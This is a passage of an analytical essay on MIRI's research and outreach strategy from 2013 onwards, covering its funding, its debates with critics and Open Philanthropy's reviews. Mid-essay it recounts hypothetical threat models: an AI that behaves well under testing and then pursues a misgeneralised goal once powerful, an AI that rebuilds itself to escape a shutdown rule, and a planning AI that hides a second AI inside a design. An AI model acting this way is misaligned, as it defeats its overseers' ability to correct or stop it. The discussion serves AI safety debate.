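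Later evidence suggests that his writing mattered. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reported on Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. Yudkowsky's works were among the top influences on several measures. However, Rose warned that these were "primarily data about success stories", so the survey has the same weakness as Muehlhauser's enquiries. Open Philanthropy also found it difficult to classify even first contacts. It had to decide, for instance, whether to credit the novel or the friend who had recommended it, and listed more than one source in about 15% of cases.

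It is fairly clear that Yudkowsky's writing had brought MIRI many of its supporters, but much less clear that new chapters were the best use of his time in 2014.

Events that year also complicated the case against direct outreach. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk drew press attention to the long-term risks of AI. Muehlhauser had already reported in MIRI's mid-2014 plan that AI researchers were beginning to ask what technical work they and their students could do. He credited university groups such as FHI and CSER, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which supports his decision to leave outreach to people with more prestige. But the researchers' interest also suggests that direct outreach could work well, even though MIRI's own talks had not.

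### Research that MIRI had meant to cut back

MIRI prioritised mathematics over expository and strategic research for 2013, but it still published 51 expository and strategic pieces that year. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) divides these by type.

| Type | Number in 2013 | Staff time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published by MIRI | 4 | No estimate |
| Papers written for journals | 4 (2 still under consideration) | No estimate |
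| Book chapters | 4 | No estimate |
| In-depth blog posts | 9 | 10–60 hours |
| Short blog posts | 14 | 5–25 hours |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | A few hours |

The total overstates how much work MIRI did in 2013. Its staff and associates had written the four book chapters in 2011 and 2012, and one was an abridged version of an older paper. MIRI had also never planned to stop strategic research altogether.

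The blog posts are harder to explain. Muehlhauser wrote 15 of the 23. If those 15 took a typical amount of time, he spent between 100 and 550 hours on them, or roughly two and a half to 14 weeks of full-time work. He could have spent some of that time on the measurements that he said he and Helm had lacked the time to develop.

Without those measurements, Muehlhauser again had to rely on his impressions. He thought the interviews had built useful relationships with experts, and readers often told him that a post had clarified something for them. But research meant to test MIRI's assumptions, or to learn something new about the future of AI, had usually changed his mind only a little. One interview, with the computer scientist Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, slightly altered MIRI's view of how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate. Muehlhauser thought it might take ten PhD theses'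 worth of work to find evidence that doubled the odds of one answer to an important strategic question over another. He took this as a reason to involve more researchers, and it also supports MIRI's decision to spend most of its own money on other work.

He did change his mind about exposition. In April 2013 he doubted that much more of it would be valuable. By February 2014 he thought it usually achieved more than new strategic research for the same effort, because MIRI and FHI had a large backlog of finished analysis that nobody had explained clearly.

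Interviews seemed even more worthwhile. The most-read item of the year, an in-depth post called "When Will AI Be Created?", had about 15,500 page views. The interviews with Esmaeilzadeh and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had about 13,500 each and took far fewer resources to produce, though page views are a poor measure of influence. MIRI published an average of 2.7 interviews a month in the second half of 2013, and Muehlhauser planned at least four a month for 2014.

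MIRI exceeded that target, with 54 interviews in 2014, or 4.5 a month. But Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of 2014 that it had decided halfway through the year to give interviews a lower priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing. Staff had begun nearly all of the 54 in 2013 or early 2014.

Other strategic work fell in 2014, to 15 analyses and five papers or chapters. MIRI had already listed two of those five for 2013. Muehlhauser judged that the amount of work was close to what he had planned.

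### Money

MIRI raised about $1.66 million between March 2013 and the end of February 2014, if the items in its fundraising review are added together.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
| Other individuals and corporate matching | $690,000 | 42% |
| Goods or services from Investling | $89,000 | 5% |
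| Affinity card and similar schemes | $5,000 | Under 1% |

McCaleb was a new donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes him as the developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency exchange systems, and Tallinn as a developer of Skype. The price of XRP, the cryptocurrency associated with Ripple, was volatile, but by late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for $227,000, so the $525,000 valuation did not look excessive.

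Muehlhauser reported that funding had grown by about 75% since 2012. Without McCaleb's gift, it would have grown by less than 20%. The comparison with 2012 is rough because MIRI's donations for that year included some for CFAR, and some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of giving money. About half of the donors surveyed mentioned being excited about the new technical research. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only people who gave in 2013, so it missed anyone who had stopped giving when MIRI changed course.

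MIRI set a "stretch" goal of raising $1.7 million in the year from March 2014. That was only slightly more than it had just raised, but to reach it without another gift like McCaleb's, MIRI would have to increase its other income by half. Muehlhauser planned to spend more of his time on fundraising and to hire a full-time director of development. MIRI had also begun to apply for grants, although he did not expect it to win much in 2014.

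MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, about 73% of the goal. The comparison is not exact, because the goal ran from March to February and the result covers the calendar year. January and February 2014 count towards both this result and the previous year's total. MIRI had also switched from cash accounting, which records money when it arrives, to accrual accounting, which records it when it is earned or promised. Neither change is likely to explain a shortfall of more than $460,000, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that MIRI had fallen far short. McCaleb gave again, but only about $105,000. Fundraising grew slightly if his gifts are excluded from both years.

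Muehlhauser explained that soon after setting the $1.7 million goal, MIRI had decided to put recruiting ahead of fundraising, which he still thought was the right choice. The decision must have come after the June plan, which repeated the goal and listed heavy fundraising among the institute's top three priorities.

MIRI's tax returns support him. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI spent $702,093 in 2013 and ended the year with net assets of $1.78 million, enough for about two and a half years at that rate. It spent $947,787 in 2014, still well below what it raised. More money would have made it easier to promise long-term jobs, but the research programme lacked staff rather than money that year.

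The new accounting method made it easier for MIRI to report on calendar years, and Muehlhauser covered 2014 in a single post. He wrote in its first footnote that it was much shorter than the 2013 review because 2013 had been unusually complicated and because, in retrospect, the five-part review had taken more effort than it was worth, though he did not estimate either the effort or the value.

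## Was mathematics the right choice? The objections and the later record

In June 2014 Muehlhauser thought that MIRI had tested its new focus and could now expand it. In the plan MIRI published that month, he proposed an overview of the technical agenda and tutorials in many cities. He also considered cash prizes for results, and advertisements in journals that mathematicians and computer scientists read.

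He gave three reasons for his confidence. MIRI had made progress on many fronts and felt that additional researchers could make much more progress, which he took to show that the agenda was "highly tractable". University groups had done well at outreach, and AI researchers had begun asking what technical work they could do.

The outreach successes support MIRI's decision to leave outreach to others, and the researchers' questions show that people wanted some kind of technical agenda. Only the research progress is evidence about the agenda MIRI chose. It shows that people could make headway on the agenda's problems, but not that solving them would make AI safer, which MIRI's critics doubted most.

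### Why MIRI chose the Löbian obstacle

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with three critics: Karnofsky, then co-CEO of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published an edited transcript (2014) and a summary (2014) that lists the main disagreements in wording all the participants accepted.

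Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI worked on the Löbian obstacle because any safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said he valued the problem because it was crisp enough for other people to work on and gave them a way to start on the broader question of how a system can reason about itself. He said the obstacle might never come up in a finished theory of AI, and he was puzzled that people kept missing this. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it wasn't a big obstacle, but thought he meant it was a small one.

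Choosing problems for their clarity is a sensible way to start a field, but it weakens Muehlhauser's evidence, because people who do so will probably make progress whether or not the problems matter.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also wanted different things from the research. Yudkowsky saw that nobody else was working on Friendly AI and concluded that MIRI should "just go do it". He had little hope of handing results to a careless AI project 30 years later, because its builders would have needed to care about safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser hoped that mathematics would attract exceptionally able people who would then think about strategy too, and he was recruiting workshop participants to a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book.

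If the theorems never help anyone design an AI, the programme fails by Yudkowsky's standard, but it could still succeed by Muehlhauser's if it brought good people into the field.

### Whether safety has to come first

Steinhardt doubted that developers had to design safety in from the start. In his view, the more technical work went into safety, the later developers could add it. Starting from scratch would need the least technical work but much more outreach.

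Yudkowsky wanted something like proof for the part of an AI that handles self-modification, not for the whole system. He was happy to use a statistically trained vision system as one component, and he agreed that formal logic was a bad fit for the outside world. But errors in self-modification can accumulate. If each modification has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that they survive 100 modifications is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Better testing might reduce the 1%, but Yudkowsky wanted a core that did not add a new risk with every change.

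He also thought that tests reveal little about how an AI will behave in very different circumstances. In his example, an AI's actual goal is to make people smile, and at first it can do that only by making them happy. It behaves well 10,000 times, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and fills the world with smiley faces.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understands the world, and that the programmers have misunderstood its goal. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and can notice them, but nothing comparable alerts it when its goals differ from those its programmers intended.

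This is a good answer to the idea that capable AI will tend to be safe. It is a weaker argument for MIRI's research, because someone could accept it and try to examine or correct the goals of trained systems instead. Amodei thought much of the disagreement depended on how hard it would be to see what an AI was planning, and how much effort developers would put into finding out. Yudkowsky expected developers to get a system working first and try to understand it afterwards.

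He was right about that, but less accurate about which systems they would build. When he suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their developers only partly understand them. Muehlhauser had already said that the fastest route to advanced AI was probably some massive kluge of machine learning and other methods. MIRI studied a very different kind of design because it hoped for stronger guarantees, so its results were always going to be hard to apply if the kluge came first.

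### Whom to persuade, and how

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it had to become an academic field like string theory, and that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI. Steinhardt was also unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for it. Yudkowsky could not see how, with a large, open field, everyone would learn to build Friendly AI before anyone learned to build an unsafe one.

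They also disagreed about why outsiders had achieved so little. Yudkowsky had noticed that people proposed theories of Friendly AI without asking, as a computer-security expert would, how those theories might fail. Karnofsky thought this was normal when people engage casually with a new subject, and that good academics would soon do better if something got them interested. Neither could prove his point in 2013, because hardly any academics had worked on the problem.

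Amodei suggested that MIRI could interest academics more easily by explaining in plain English what a problem was and why it mattered, then leaving them to formalise it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else took it up. In the agreed summary Steinhardt sided with Amodei, but in the transcript he told Yudkowsky to expect more engagement with Yudkowsky's approach, because people would be getting an easy paper.

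The group tried this out. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from shutting it down. Steinhardt suggested running any program with an added rule that it must halt on receiving a certain signal. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without it as soon as it could. After several more attempts Steinhardt thought he understood the problem, but he believed other problems had to be worked on first. So plain English was enough for an able researcher, but he had Yudkowsky there to correct him, and a reader of a web page would not.

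Steinhardt criticised MIRI's communication more directly when he met Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014. According to MIRI's paraphrased transcript (2014), he thought that differences in culture and style put researchers off more than inferential distance did. Some of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website were claims he disagreed with, such as the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He thought MIRI could motivate its work without them, by arguing that autonomous systems were becoming more common and that badly engineered ones would cause harm. He also found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear, and better at winning converts than at persuading sceptical academics.

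Muehlhauser had drafted a similar argument himself, but he still thought inferential distance was a large part of the trouble. AI researchers would tell him that advanced AI was 300 years away, then admit they had never considered how quickly the number of researchers was growing. Steinhardt replied that most of them simply wanted to work on the next hard problem, and that MIRI should show them one.

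They partly agreed about research. Steinhardt did not think decision theory was likely to be relevant to AI safety. He would have directed people towards turning intuitive requirements into formal specifications, more flexible ways of verifying programs, and tools for interpreting AI systems. Muehlhauser said that program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification, might be even more likely to help than decision theory. But other people were already putting far more money into it, and he knew that Yudkowsky would consider little of that work useful. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, therefore had doubts about part of the agenda five months before he declared the focus validated.

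### The case for more strategic research

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to LessWrong, thought MIRI should have put more effort into strategy. In 2013 he argued this with Muehlhauser in the comments on his own 2012 post, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*.

Dai believed that Friendly AI was even harder than MIRI supposed. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* he pointed out that a team would need correct solutions to a wide range of philosophical problems, and that past attempts at philosophy gave little reason to expect it would find them. He also thought the research might speed up AI in general. Someone who came for the mathematics might get interested in making AI more capable, or find that solving a safety problem required it. Dai saw no such danger in drawing people into strategic research, which very few people were working on.

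Muehlhauser answered that MIRI did more strategic work than Dai had noticed. He also expected the technical research to answer strategic questions, such as how hard the mathematics was and which parts MIRI could hand to others. Dai asked what MIRI had learned from it. "Very little so far," Muehlhauser replied, because the programme was new.

Dai also challenged one of the reasons MIRI gave in April 2013 for limiting strategic research, that newcomers would struggle to catch up with analysis nobody had written down. He said they only needed to catch up with what was public. Even if they repeated some of what Yudkowsky and Shulman already knew, others could read and criticise their work. Dai's argument seems right, and Muehlhauser conceded that he did not want to discourage such work.

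Dai's fear that the research might speed up AI is harder to assess. MIRI's theorems about proof and self-reference seem to have contributed little to the neural networks that followed. If so, the research probably did little harm of this kind, for the same reason that it has done little to make those networks safe.

### Open Philanthropy's assessments

The most thorough outside review came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky ran, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI sent five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics and consulted four technical advisers. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

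Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper did much better. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. There was strong agreement that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed, and deep learning looks like the most probable route.

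The review was not entirely independent of the earlier argument, since Steinhardt and Amodei were two of the four advisers. But a third, Christiano, had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for the necessary discussion. That may be true, but it fits badly with MIRI's 2013 argument that a mathematician can quickly understand a well-defined problem.

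Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its own judgement, and it thought MIRI had helped draw attention to the problem of giving AI the right values and could bring more technical people into the field. These reasons are much closer to Muehlhauser's case for the programme than to Yudkowsky's. Open Philanthropy also agreed with Steinhardt about communication, believing that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

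A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), published by MIRI, reported that MIRI's paper on logical induction had improved the funder's opinion of its technical work. This was accurate but incomplete. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), one outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed the paper very favourably, but the advisers' opinions on balance still left the funder sceptical. It now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and it was less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI because it had made several other grants in the area. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years and saw much the same pros and cons.

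The larger grants are therefore good evidence that the mathematics had produced at least one impressive result, but weaker evidence that mathematics was the best thing for MIRI to work on.

### How MIRI's own priorities changed

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then executive director, wrote that a major project had "largely failed". He meant research that MIRI had begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, not the mathematics of 2013. The project looked for a new basis for AI that would be easier to make safe than the usual methods of training neural networks. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too difficult, or whether the theory was wrong.

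MIRI continued other theoretical work closer to its 2013 programme. Garrabrant, for instance, had developed "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings.

The failure is still some evidence about the earlier choice, because both programmes were based on the assumption that safe AI would need foundations designed for the purpose. MIRI's most practical attempt to build those foundations had not worked after three years. By 2017 MIRI's leaders were more excited about the new research than about the older mathematics.

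MIRI made a much bigger change in 2023 but did not announce it until early 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that public communication and policy had become its top priority. The institute had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) described communication mainly as a way to support that policy goal. MIRI (2024) also ranked research on technical governance, which studies how such rules could work in practice, above research on alignment, the newer name for getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Later in 2024 it parted with its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the line of research begun in 2013.

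MIRI was now doing the kind of public outreach it had cut back a decade earlier, but the earlier cut may still have been right. Few politicians were thinking about advanced AI in 2013. By 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, and MIRI thought much less time remained. A research programme that might take decades could be reasonable in 2013 and hopeless ten years later. The return to outreach does show that MIRI did not believe its research had brought a solution close.

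MIRI also later moved closer to its critics on how easy it is to get people to act on safety issues. In October 2013, Karnofsky and Amodei had said it was relatively easy. Yudkowsky had disagreed, and doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. In 2025, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues to a general audience that nobody should build superintelligent AI with current methods.

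In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, giving a personal view of the institute's bets, counted the book and the Agent Foundations team as clear successes. The employee wrote that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but that a research push involving many people in "2020/2021" had achieved essentially nothing. That push may be the project Soares wrote about, although his dates are earlier. An employee's opinion in a fundraising discussion is not strong evidence. But if the employee is right about the team's influence, the mathematics did some of what Muehlhauser had hoped, even without leading to a safe design.

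### Whether the hardest problems should have waited

Karnofsky had published a long critique of the institute in 2012, arguing that it had neglected "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A far more powerful AI might also show people its plans instead of carrying them out. When he returned to the idea in October 2013, he thought that software might well develop this way by default and that MIRI should take the possibility seriously. He stressed that he was not proposing a safe design.

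Yudkowsky thought people would end up following plans they did not understand. Someone might ask for a way to cure malaria and receive a design containing a second AI labelled as an efficiency component. He also expected an AI able to make such plans to be strongly goal-directed already. A system without goals might be possible, but he guessed it would take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI.

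Karnofsky therefore thought it strange to attack the hardest problems with "pure theory" before better AI tools existed. He considered Friendly AI so difficult that the chance of solving it without such tools was basically zero. Yudkowsky replied that AI might progress so fast that there would be no time left to use the tools once they were good enough. He also said it was not clear that an AI could be extremely helpful with these problems and still be safe.

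AI tools can now do some of this work, as Karnofsky expected. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers could reduce alignment failures that people had already described well.

That doesn't settle the harder part of the disagreement. In 2013 nobody had described most of MIRI's problems well, and much of its work consisted of turning vague worries about AI into precise questions. If AI tools help most once a question is precise, that work was worth starting early, and proving the theorems by hand could have waited. But the value of the early work depends on whether MIRI chose questions that matter, and getting answers faster doesn't help with that choice.

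Yudkowsky's objection about time also remains unanswered. Success in handling familiar failures does not show that people could safely rely on an AI more capable than themselves, or that they would have enough time to use its help.
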